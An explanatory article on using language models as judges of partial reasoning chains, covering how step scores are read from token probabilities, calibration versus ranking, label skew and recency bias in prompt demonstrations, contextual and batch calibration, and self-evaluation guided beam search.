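# Language models as judges of intermediate reasoning steps: score calibration, the effect of examples, and bias toward low scores

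## How a language model is asked to score unfinished reasoning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve many problems by writing out their reasoning in steps before they give an answer. It is often useful to know whether the reasoning is on track before it ends. A simple way to check is to show a language model the problem and the steps written so far, before any final answer, and ask it for a label, number or probability. The problem and these steps together form a *partial chain*, and the model's output is a *step score*. A model that gives such a score without any training for the task is a *judge*.

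A search procedure that keeps several partial chains of reasoning uses these scores to decide which to extend, and permanently drops, or *prunes*, the rest. A sound chain that is scored too low may therefore never reach its answer. The score depends on the prompt as well as the reasoning, and prompts often contain *demonstrations*, which are worked examples, each with the verdict or score it should receive. If most of the demonstrations are negative, the judge might be more likely to judge the reasoning that follows negatively. Few experiments have tested this directly, and not all of their results support it.

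### A problem, three steps and a prompt

A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls loose and packs the rest in bags of 6. Each bag sells for 5 dollars. How much do the bags bring in? Suppose a model has written three steps:

1. 4 × 12 = 48 rolls.
2. 48 − 30 = 18 rolls are left.
3. 18 ÷ 6 = 3 bags.

The multiplication that gives 15 dollars is still missing, so this is a partial chain. A minimal judge prompt for it has an instruction and a blank to fill:

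> Here is a problem and the start of a solution. Is the last step correct? Reply Yes or No.
>
> Problem: (the baker's rolls)
> Steps so far: (steps 1 to 3)
> Verdict:

The judge continues the text after "Verdict:", ideally with "Yes". A prompt with demonstrations has the same instruction and the same blank, with finished cases in between:

> Problem: Tom has 3 packs of 8 cards and loses 5 cards. How many are left?
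> Steps so far: 3 × 8 = 24 cards.
> Verdict: Yes
>
> Problem: Ana cuts a 20-metre rope into 4 equal pieces. How long are two of them?
> Steps so far: 20 ÷ 4 = 6 metres.
> Verdict: No

These two demonstrations are balanced. If four out of five demonstrations ended in "No", the set would have *label skew*, an unequal share of positive and negative verdicts, even though the problem about the baker's rolls would be the same.

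### Correct so far, or still able to succeed?

The prompt above asks whether a step is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. If the baker's chain had opened with 4 × 12 = 46, the next line, 46 − 30 = 16, would subtract correctly but give the wrong number of rolls. It is unclear whether that line is "correct", so the paper labels the whole chain up to a given step. Once a chain contains an error, every longer version of it also counts as wrong, so the earliest error is the useful one to find.

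A judge can also be asked whether the partial chain can still reach a right answer. Suppose the task is to pay exactly 30 cents using only 25-cent and 10-cent coins, and the chain begins: "Take a 25-cent coin. 30 − 25 = 5 cents remain." The coin is allowed and the subtraction is right, so a judge scoring correctness should pass this step. But neither coin can make up the remaining 5 cents, so a judge scoring the chain's prospects should fail the step, even though a later step could still take the coin back.

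Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, insist on keeping the two apart: correctness is a fact about the present step, while prospects are a forecast. The forecast has a precise form. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, define the quality of a partial chain as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem *x* and the steps up to *t*:

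$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The probability that a partial chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer can't be observed directly. Researchers usually estimate it by having a model continue the chain *N* times and calculating *K*/*N*, where *K* is the number of continuations that end in the right answer. This estimate is rough. With 16 continuations and a true probability of one half, its standard deviation is 0.125, so either 6 or 10 successes would be unremarkable. The estimate also depends on which model continues the chain, since a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may make mistakes after correct steps.

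The choice of question has measurable effects. Zhang and colleagues labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions in two ways, by counting successful continuations and by prompting a judge to verify each step. They then trained a scoring model on each set of labels. The model trained on continuation counts was marginally better at choosing among eight answers (65.9% against 65.3% accuracy) but clearly worse at finding the first wrong step in a solution (a score of 40.1 against 46.5).

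Real prompts differ on this point. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, gives sample prompts for searching over partial chains. One is "Is this a valid partial solution?" Another asks how many more steps the solution needs, which is closer to the second question above but not the same. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also shows its judge the reasoning that follows the step, and tells it to mark the step incorrect if that later reasoning had to repair a flaw in it, even if the final answer is right. In Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues' *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a system for generating arguments and stories, the judge gives a single score between 0 and 1 that covers both coherence with earlier steps and the projected quality of the finished text, so a low score could mean that the step is bad or that the finished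 text is unlikely to be good.

### Reading the score

The simplest score to read from a judge's reply is a word label, such as "Yes" or "No". Some systems use more than two labels. Tree of Thoughts, a search method from 2023, uses "sure", "maybe" and "impossible", which a program then converts into numbers. The judge can also write a number itself, such as 7 on a scale from 1 to 9. Written numbers look more exact than they are. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the confidence figures that models write about their own answers as often badly scaled, even where they may rank the answers sensibly.

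Behind the written reply there is more information. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns every possible next token a raw value, called a logit, from which its probability follows. A program can compare the logits *z* of just two tokens:

$$p(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

Logits of 2 and 1 give a score of 0.73. Li and colleagues use this formula in a trained model, and *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) describes the same practice of using the likelihood of tokens such as "yes" or "correct" as the score. This score is more informative than the word alone, because a judge that writes its most likely word will write "Yes" whether the probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

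The same idea extends to a numerical scale. If *p*(*k*) is the probability that the judge's next token is the score *k*, on a scale from 1 to *K*, the mean score is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k \, p(k)$$

Suppose that for one partial chain the judge puts probability 0.40 on a score of 3, 0.35 on 7 and 0.25 on 8. The most likely score is 3, but the mean is 1.2 + 2.45 + 2.0 = 5.65. For another chain it puts 0.90 on 3 and 0.10 on 2, so the most likely score is also 3, but the mean is 2.9. A program that reads only the written score would rate the two chains equally, even though the judge put 0.60 probability on a score of 7 or 8 for the first chain and none on a score above 3 for the second.

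*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how much this matters. Four models judged pairs of responses in which humans had marked the better one, and the paper measured how often each way of reading the judge's output agreed with the human choice. The mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the difference came from ties. When judges scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the mean still matched the human choice about 70% of the time.

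They also found that asking the judge to explain itself before scoring often made its scoring worse. An explanation commits the judge to one line of thought, and its probabilities then concentrate around one score. For GPT-4o, the average spread fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. When the mean was used as the score, judges that gave no explanation did better in 30 of 40 comparisons.

These were finished responses, scored with no demonstrations in the prompt, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to partial chains. Taking the mean also treats the difference between 3 and 4 as equal to the difference between 7 and 8. If the program found no valid score in the expected place in the judge's output, it entered a 1, the minimum. A judge that often broke the format would therefore look harsh, whatever the quality of the text.

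### Calibration, discrimination and the threshold

Scores can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely scores match the share of steps that are sound. For example, about 70% of the steps scored 0.7 should be sound. *Discrimination* is how reliably sound steps score higher than unsound ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall. Here are six invented steps with a judge's scores, and the same scores halved.

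| Step | Sound? | Score | Half the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | yes | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| C | no | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| D | yes | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| E | no | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| F | no | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Six steps are far too few for a real test, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The top three original scores average 0.67, and two of those three steps are sound. The bottom three average 0.33, and one of those three is sound. In both groups, the average score matches the fraction of sound steps. Halving the scores lowers the averages to 0.33 and 0.17 but doesn't change which steps are sound, so the mean gap between average score and fraction sound rises from 0 to 0.25. Researchers call this mean gap the expected calibration error, and usually compute it with ten groups instead of two.

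The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sound item scores above a randomly chosen unsound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table has nine such pairs, and the sound step scores higher in eight of them (D scores below C), so the AUROC is 0.89. Halving the scores leaves it at 0.89 because the order is the same. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that AUROC uses only the ranking, whereas calibration error treats the score as a probability of being right, which a token probability is not necessarily.

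Conversely, if all six steps scored 0.5, calibration would be perfect because half of them are sound, but the scores would not distinguish sound steps from unsound ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point more generally. A milder form of the problem appeared in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026), a study of multiple-choice medical questions, where a verification stage pulled all confidence scores towards the model's true accuracy. Calibration improved, but the ranking stayed the same or got slightly worse.

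To turn scores into decisions, a program uses a *decision threshold* and accepts any step that scores at or above it. With the original scores and a threshold of 0.5, the program accepts A, B and C. It makes a *false acceptance* on C, which is unsound, and a *false rejection* on D, which is sound. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 corrects the error on D but not the one on C, and raising it to 0.6 does the reverse. No threshold gets all six steps right, because the unsound step C scores higher than the sound step D.

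If the program applies the same threshold of 0.5 to the halved scores, it rejects everything. There are now three false rejections and no false acceptances, even though the judge's ranking is as good as before. A threshold of 0.25 would restore the original decisions, but choosing it requires knowing that the scores have dropped.

Whether a general drop in scores does harm therefore depends on how the program uses them. Sharon distinguishes pruning by rank, which keeps the best few chains at each level, from pruning by a fixed threshold. A program that keeps the best three would still select A, B and C after the scores were halved. Ranking doesn't help, though, when the judge can only answer "Yes" or "No". Such an answer has a built-in threshold of about 0.5, so if the judge's probabilities fell by half, it would answer "No" for all six steps and leave no order to rank them by. A skewed set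 of demonstrations might also lower scores unevenly. If it lowered the scores of some sound steps more than those of unsound ones, the judge would also become worse at telling the two apart.

### Prompted judges, trained models and the uses of a score

A *process reward model* returns the same kind of score, but it learns to do so from reasoning steps labeled by human annotators, by a judge, or from counts of successful continuations. A judge gets its task from the prompt alone, so its demonstrations matter a lot. Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Bamberger and colleagues, for instance, call their evaluator of intermediate steps a process reward model even when it is a prompted judge.

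Training can make a given model a much better judge. Li and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model to pick one of 16 candidate answers on four reasoning benchmarks. Its picks were on average 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a single attempt without training, and 7.8 points more accurate after ordinary process-reward training. But a strong model with only a prompt can beat a model trained for the task. In Zhang and colleagues' test of finding the first wrong step, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9, while their best process reward model scored 78.3.

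Step scores have three main uses. In search, people use them to choose which partial chains to continue. For example, the system of Bamberger and colleagues scores every candidate at a given depth and keeps the top few. In checking, people use them to find the first faulty step in an existing solution, so the result depends directly on the score threshold for calling a step faulty. People also use them to choose among finished answers, which requires combining each answer's step scores into one. Zhang and colleagues advise multiplying the scores or taking the lowest if each is the probability that a step is correct. If each is a forecast of success, they advise using the last score, since it already takes the whole solution into account.

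When the program multiplies step scores, their overall level can change the ranking of answers. If a three-step answer scores 0.8 on every step and a five-step answer scores 0.9 on every step, the products are 0.51 and 0.59, so the longer answer ranks higher. If every score is halved, the products become 0.064 and 0.018, and the shorter answer ranks higher. A judge that scored every step more harshly would therefore favour short solutions.

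## GPT-3 and the labels of its examples

The idea that skewed examples can bias a model's verdicts comes from experiments on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, without the later training that makes chatbots follow instructions, so users set it a task by writing a few solved examples into the prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the choice of examples mattered. Its classification tasks were to label film reviews as positive or negative, to sort questions, news stories and encyclopedia entries into categories, and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The last task is the closest to judging reasoning, which the paper did not test.

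The results depended heavily on the order of the examples, which ought not to matter. With four film reviews as examples, the smallest GPT-3 in the study (2.7 billion parameters) labeled from 54.3% to 93.4% of new reviews correctly, depending on the order. Guessing would get about 50%. With two examples, a negative review followed by a positive one gave 88.5%, and swapping them gave 51.3%.

### Three biases

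Zhao and colleagues trace these swings to three biases. *Majority-label bias* is the tendency to predict whichever label appears most often in the prompt. When more of the example reviews had one label, the 2.7-billion-parameter model heavily favoured that label, although the test reviews were evenly split. A single example is the extreme case of label skew, and it can lower accuracy. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating that example's topic.

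*Recency bias* is a tendency to favor the labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the effect of the majority label. After three positive reviews and one final negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Counting the labels in a step judge's prompt is therefore not enough to predict the direction of its bias. A prompt with mostly "correct" demonstrations could still make the judge harsh if the last one is "incorrect".

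*Common-token bias* is GPT-3's tendency to favour words that were frequent in its training text, regardless of the demonstrations. On the 14-topic task, where every topic was equally common, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". A judge might likewise lean toward "correct" or "incorrect" even with no examples in its prompt.

The combined effect was usually a simple shift in the scores. With one prompt for film reviews, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, so the usual threshold of 0.5 produced many false positives. A threshold of 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. The scores still separated positive reviews from negative ones, and only their level was off, much like the halved scores in the table of six steps above.

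### Correct labels and the order of examples

Correct verdicts in a judge's examples may matter less than one would expect. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets and six models, including GPT-3, performance usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance more, by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Much of the benefit of examples apparently came from showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

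Picking labels at random also changes their mix, since it makes rare labels as likely as common ones. When Min and colleagues drew the random labels in the proportions of the real data, the loss shrank from 1.9 to 1.3 points for one model and from 5.0 to 3.5 for another, so roughly a third of the loss came from the wrong mix of labels. Both results come from a reversed set-up, in which the model estimates how likely the text is given each label. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) cites this work as evidence that the mix of labels affects a model's output more than their correctness does. The experiments don't quite establish that, because Min and colleagues never compared, for example, mostly positive examples with mostly negative ones. Correctness also has some effect, since GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification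 when every label was wrong.

A model can still favor one label when the examples are balanced. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) took two positive and two negative film reviews and tried all 24 orders on GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. With most of the failing prompts, the models gave one label much more often than the other.

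Good orders did not carry over between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on a version about half that size. Lu and colleagues also compared the patterns of labels alone, such as two negatives followed by two positives, and the best patterns also differed between models. This seems inconsistent with a recency bias that works the same way in every model. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.6 points on film reviews, but it was 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. *Order Matters* (2025) also found that orders that work well everywhere are hard to identify. Anyone who tunes a judge's examples on one model should therefore retest them on a new model before switching to it.

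### Contextual calibration

If a prompt mostly shifts the scores, it should be possible to measure the shift and take it out. Zhao and colleagues call their method for this *contextual calibration*. For a step judge, it would work like this:

1. Keep the instruction and the demonstrations, but replace the problem and its steps with an input that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Read the probability of each label. If the prompt had no bias, the method assumes, each of the two labels would get 0.5.
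3. Score a real partial chain with the same prompt, and divide each label's probability by its probability for the empty input.
4. Divide the two results by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

If *p* is the judge's probability of "correct" for the real chain and *c* is its probability of "correct" for the empty input, the corrected score is

$$p' = \frac{p/c}{p/c + (1-p)/(1-c)}$$

Suppose a judge assigns "correct" a probability of only 0.4 for the sound chain about the baker's rolls. The same prompt with the empty input gives "correct" a probability of 0.2.

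| | "correct" | "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Baker's chain | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After dividing | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| After making the sum 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The verdict changes from "incorrect" to "correct", which corrects a false rejection. The formula gives 0.5 when *p* equals *c*, so the procedure is equivalent to moving the decision threshold from 0.5 to the score of the empty input, here 0.2.

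"Calibration" has a different meaning here from the one defined earlier. Zhao and colleagues compare their method to zeroing a weighing scale and distinguish it from matching scores to frequencies, so a corrected score of 0.73 does not mean that 73% of such steps are sound.

In their tests, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs. With four film reviews as examples, the correction raised the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%. The biggest gain for GPT-3 was on the task with 14 topics, where the largest model rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. That prompt had no examples, so the correction could not have been removing the effect of skewed labels. With one example in the prompt, the smallest model gained almost as much on the same task, rising from 25.9% to 61.6%.

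### What should replace the empty input?

The method assumes that the empty input is neutral, which is doubtful when a model judges reasoning steps. "N/A" isn't a correct reasoning step, so a judge that gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.8 may be right. The correction would then treat a sensible verdict as bias and make the judge too lenient. The choice of empty input mattered even for film reviews, where accuracy with one example in the prompt was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man."

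Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, sort label bias into three kinds. *Vanilla-label bias* comes from the label words and includes the common-token bias. *Context-label bias* comes from the prompt, including the most common label among its examples and their order. *Domain-label bias*, which they were the first to describe, comes from the vocabulary of the task, so an input of "N/A" can't reveal it. They found that GPT-J had no preference when asked whether random English words were hateful or neutral. When they drew the random words from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the tweets were split almost evenly between the two labels.

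Their remedy is to replace "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, about as many as a typical input has, and to average over 20 such samples. Over 24 datasets, this improved the average score of GPT-J by 20% and that of GPT-3 by 18%. On three sets of tweets, with instructions in the prompt, it also raised the score of text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, from 64.1 to 68.1, while contextual calibration lowered it to 56.7. For judging steps, though, random words and numbers from worked solutions have the same weakness as "N/A", because they don't form a sound step either.

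The trouble gets worse when the input has two parts that must fit together, as a problem and its steps do. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) had PaLM 2, a Google model, decide whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, and the model leans toward yes. Contextual calibration cut accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%, and calibrating with random words instead cut it to 65.6%.

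Zhou and colleagues use real inputs instead. *Batch calibration* scores a batch of them with the same prompt, averages the scores for each label and removes each label's average from its scores. The inputs don't need known answers, and about ten are enough. Accuracy on the question task rose slightly, to 82.5%. Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for the smaller of two PaLM 2 models and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger.

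But the average of a batch also reflects how many of its items really are positive. Most reasoning steps are sound. According to *Athena* (2025), a paper on process reward models, 76% of the steps in PRM800K, a large collection of labelled reasoning steps, carry the label "good", 12% "neutral" and 12% "bad". Suppose a judge has no bias at all and its average score for "correct" over such a batch is 0.76. Dividing by the average turns a score of 0.70 into 0.42:

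$$\frac{0.70/0.76}{0.70/0.76 + 0.30/0.24} \approx 0.42$$

The correction would make this judge reject steps that it had rightly accepted. Zhou and colleagues offer a version that uses labelled examples to set the correction's strength. It added only about one point to the average in their tests, but it would be a sensible precaution here.

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that contextual calibration uses only the first token of a label. That token would not distinguish labels such as "correct" and "correct but incomplete", which begin with the same word. The paper proposes correcting the probability of the whole label.

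### Why the ranking stays the same

However well one chooses the empty input, contextual calibration can't make a judge with a fixed prompt and two labels better at ranking steps. The corrected score rises whenever the original score rises, so the order never changes. Take the six steps from the earlier table, with all scores halved, and suppose the empty input gets 0.25. The corrected scores are:

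| Step | Sound? | Halved score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| B | yes | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| C | no | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| D | yes | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| E | no | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| F | no | 0.10 | 0.25 |

After the correction, the judge accepts A, B and C at a threshold of 0.5 instead of rejecting everything, which is an improvement. But it still ranks C and D in the wrong order, and the correction doesn't help a search that ranks steps.

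The order can change if the judge scores different steps with different prompts, because each prompt then gets its own correction. It can also change if there are more than two labels. On a scale from 1 to 3, for example, the judge might split its probability for chain X evenly between 1 and 3, and for chain Y put 0.9 on 2 and 0.1 on 3. The mean scores are 2.0 for X and 2.1 for Y, so Y ranks higher. If the empty input gets probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for 1, 2 and 3, the correction raises the mean for X to 2.5 and leaves Y at 2.1.

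In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) tested contextual calibration on numerical scales with five open models. They used it as a baseline for their own method, which aims to reduce models' preference for particular numbers. The average rank correlation with human scores rose on all four tasks, such as from 0.62 to 0.68 for judging how similar two sentences are. The correlation fell for some models, so calibration doesn't always improve the ranking.

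### Do newer models still follow the labels?

GPT-3 is several generations old, so the size of its biases is weak evidence about current judges. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open multilingual models, includes a similar test with four film reviews in the prompt. Larger models and models with instruction training followed the majority label less. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) used computer science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and rearranged the example questions so that the right answer was always the same letter. Smaller models' performance changed significantly, and larger models still showed the effect.

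*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports from earlier work that how much skew a model can tolerate varies widely between models and tasks. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), models saw a single example and then decided whether one sentence follows from another. Most did best when the example was labeled "entailment", meaning the sentence does follow, but for one model the label made no statistically significant difference.

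Even strong instruction-tuned models can become more one-sided when a prompt includes examples. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort students by learning style. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o identified 112 of 114 "sensing" learners and none of the 39 "intuitive" ones. For another pair of styles, the examples reversed which style the model favored. The study compared prompts with and without examples, so it doesn't show how much of this came from the mix of labels in the examples.

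Reasoning models write a long chain of thought between reading the examples and giving a verdict. This might weaken the effect of the examples' labels, but these results don't show whether it does. The chain of thought also makes contextual calibration riskier. Wang and colleagues found that written explanations concentrate a judge's probabilities on one score. Contextual calibration divides by the judge's probabilities for an empty input, which gives erratic results when one of them is close to zero. If an empty input gets 0.001 for "correct", a step's score of 0.01 becomes 0.91 after calibration.

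For reasoning steps, *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) used prompts with 128 to 1,024 earlier cases, of which 66% to 95% were correct steps. In one comparison, ordinary prompting with these examples caught 42 of 104 wrong steps, while the paper's own method caught 93 and still accepted 95.8% of the correct steps. The missed errors are consistent with majority-label bias, but the comparison was between methods, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with the skew. The skew here was also toward "correct" and the mistakes were false acceptances, whereas the worry about harsh judges concerns a skew toward "incorrect". When Ahmad and colleagues varied the labels in a judge's prompt, mostly positive examples made it more lenient, but mostly negative ones did not make it harsher.

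## Beam search guided by the model's own step scores

The GPT-3 experiments used the probability of a label after a few demonstrations to classify short texts such as film reviews. *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of score to partial chains of reasoning. The score guides a *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of partial chains after each step. The same model writes and judges the steps, with a different prompt for each task. In most of the experiments, this was Codex, an OpenAI model built for writing code.

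### A multiple-choice question about each step

After each step, the judge's prompt asks whether the step is "(A) Correct" or "(B) Incorrect". The step score *C* is the probability that the model answers A, given the demonstrations, the problem *x* and the steps so far:

$$C(s_t) = \Pr(\text{A} \mid \text{demonstrations}, x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

Xie and colleagues made the demonstrations by hand from model-written solutions to training problems. They used five for GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. In one, a customer pays $60 for CDs at $7 each plus a single $4 shipping charge. The third step wrongly adds the shipping charge to the price of every CD. The third and fourth steps are labelled incorrect, and the other three are labelled correct.

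The last two verdicts are inconsistent about the earlier mistake. The fourth step, 60 ÷ 11 = 5.45, divides correctly but uses the wrong price, and its verdict is "incorrect". The fifth step gives the answer as 5, also wrong because of the earlier mistake, but its verdict is "correct", followed by a remark that the number is wrong. The remark can't affect the score, because the program reads the probability of the letter before any explanation. A judge that followed this example closely could give a wrong final answer a high score.

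### What examples did for calibration

The format comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They called the probability the model gave to "(A) True" P(True). On answers taken from existing multiple-choice tests, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

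Judging its own answers was harder for the model. Without examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated, but its discrimination between correct and incorrect answers improved much less. Like contextual calibration, the examples mostly corrected the level of the scores.

Kadavath and colleagues picked these examples at random from the test questions. If the proposed answers in them came from the model being tested, the mix of "True" and "False" would have roughly matched how often that model was right. This skew is useful information, because a model that fails most maths problems would see mostly "False" examples and would be right to give low scores. Kadavath and colleagues report that some small models were well calibrated only because they got nearly every question wrong and gave trivial predictions.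 The experiment can't show how much of this calibration came from the examples and how much from the models' own assessment of the answers.

They also tried a fixed prompt with six examples, three true and three false. The last two were false, so a recency bias would have lowered the scores. Even so, the largest model scored almost all arithmetic answers above 0.5. On GSM8K and programming problems, which need long answers, the fixed prompt seemed to work better than 20 examples from the task itself. These tasks are the closest to judging chains of reasoning, so adding examples may not help a step judge.

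Later training can also worsen calibration. When Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained further on human feedback, its probabilities were much too extreme. Dividing its logits by 2.5, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.86, largely fixed this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one Mistral model on question answering. The version trained on preferences between answers was clearly miscalibrated, while the original and a version trained on example replies were better calibrated. The effect of model size is less clear. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were usually better at judging their own answers, but *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five recent models and found that size had no systematic effect on how well the scores ranked answers.

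### From step scores to a choice of chains

Xie and colleagues combine the judge's score for each step with *P*, the probability that the model gave to the step when writing it. They weight the two equally and multiply over the steps:

$$E(s_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \sqrt{P(s_i)\, C(s_i)}$$

A step with *P* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.9 multiplies the chain's score by 0.67. If the judge's score *C* is 0.1 instead, the factor is 0.22, and it stays in the chain's score in every later round. On GSM8K, using both *P* and *C* gave 80.2% accuracy, compared with 74.5% and 77.1% with only one of them.

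With Codex, the search keeps five chains and samples 16 continuations of each, which makes 80 candidates per step. It then draws five of these at random, without repeats, with probabilities that depend on their scores:

$$\Pr(\text{keep } s_{1:t}) \propto \exp\left(\frac{E(s_{1:t})}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature *τ* sets how random the draw is. At a temperature near zero, the search simply keeps the highest scores.

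### What low scores do to a random draw

Suppose two chains have combined scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the temperature is 0.1. The odds in favour of the better chain are *e*⁸ to *e*⁶, or about 7.4 to 1. If both scores are halved to 0.4 and 0.3, the odds fall to *e*⁴ to *e*³, or about 2.7 to 1. In a single draw between the two, the chance of picking the better chain drops from 88% to 73%.

Low scores therefore make the choice between chains less decisive, but they don't rule any chain out. Even a chain with a score of zero has a weight of *e*⁰ = 1 and may survive, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have dropped both chains after their scores were halved.

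The blurring can build up as the chains get longer. If a harsh prompt halved every step score, the square root would make each step multiply the combined score by an extra 0.71. The combined score would be half its normal value after two steps and an eighth after six. After six steps, combined scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would become 0.1 and 0.075, and at a temperature of 0.1 the odds would favor the higher-scoring chain by only 1.3 to 1. Xie and colleagues avoid this by halving the temperature after every step, which sharpens the choice faster than the falling scores blur it.

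The search used random draws only when several different chains were needed to vote on the answer. The temperature then started at 0.5 for solutions written as programs and 0.2 for solutions in ordinary prose. At 0.5, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give odds of 1.5 to 1, so the first choices were already fairly random. If all the scores were halved, the odds would fall to 1.2 to 1. For single answers the temperature was zero, so halving all the scores would not have changed the choices.

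An uneven drop in scores is more harmful. If a skewed prompt lowered only the better chain's score, from 0.8 to 0.4, the worse chain would become the more likely pick. The better chain would still win about 12% of draws between the two at a temperature of 0.1, but none at a temperature of zero.

### Accuracy and cost

Xie and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic and commonsense questions. For the arithmetic questions, the model wrote short Python programs, which a computer ran to get the answer. AQuA has multiple-choice algebra questions, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The table compares the method with ordinary prompting of the same Codex model. In the rows marked "vote", the final answer is the most common one among several chains.

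| Benchmark | Ordinary prompting | With step scores | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, with step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one chain | 72.0% | 80.2% | 300 | 27,700 |
| GSM8K, vote | 80.4% | 85.5% | 7,400 | 550,000 |
| AQuA, one chain | 54.1% | 55.9% | not reported | not reported |
| AQuA, vote | 58.6% | 64.2% | not reported | not reported |
| StrategyQA, one chain | 73.2% | 77.2% | 60 | 11,600 |

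Accuracy rose in every row, but the new method used far more tokens. On GSM8K, a single chain chosen with step scores was about as accurate as an ordinary vote (80.2% against 80.4%) and used nearly four times as many tokens. The new method's token counts include the judge's input.

A fairer test gave both methods similar amounts of computation, using Llama-2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Guiding the search with step scores still helped on GSM8K, where accuracy was 46.1% against 41.8% for an ordinary vote. The gain on AQuA was small (31.5% against 30.7%), and on StrategyQA the guided search did slightly worse (70.6% against 71.0%).

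Part of the difference may be due to the length of the chains, since longer chains give a judge more chances to catch an error before it affects later steps. In the Codex experiments, the gain rose from the shortest solutions to the longest, from 5.5 to 9.8 percentage points on GSM8K and from 0.3 to 3.4 on StrategyQA.

### Right answers with low scores

The scores themselves were also less informative on commonsense questions. Xie and colleagues compared the scores of solutions that reached the right answer with the scores of those that did not. The two groups differed substantially in arithmetic but hardly at all on StrategyQA. On both, the judge's score separated the groups better than the model's probability of writing the text did.

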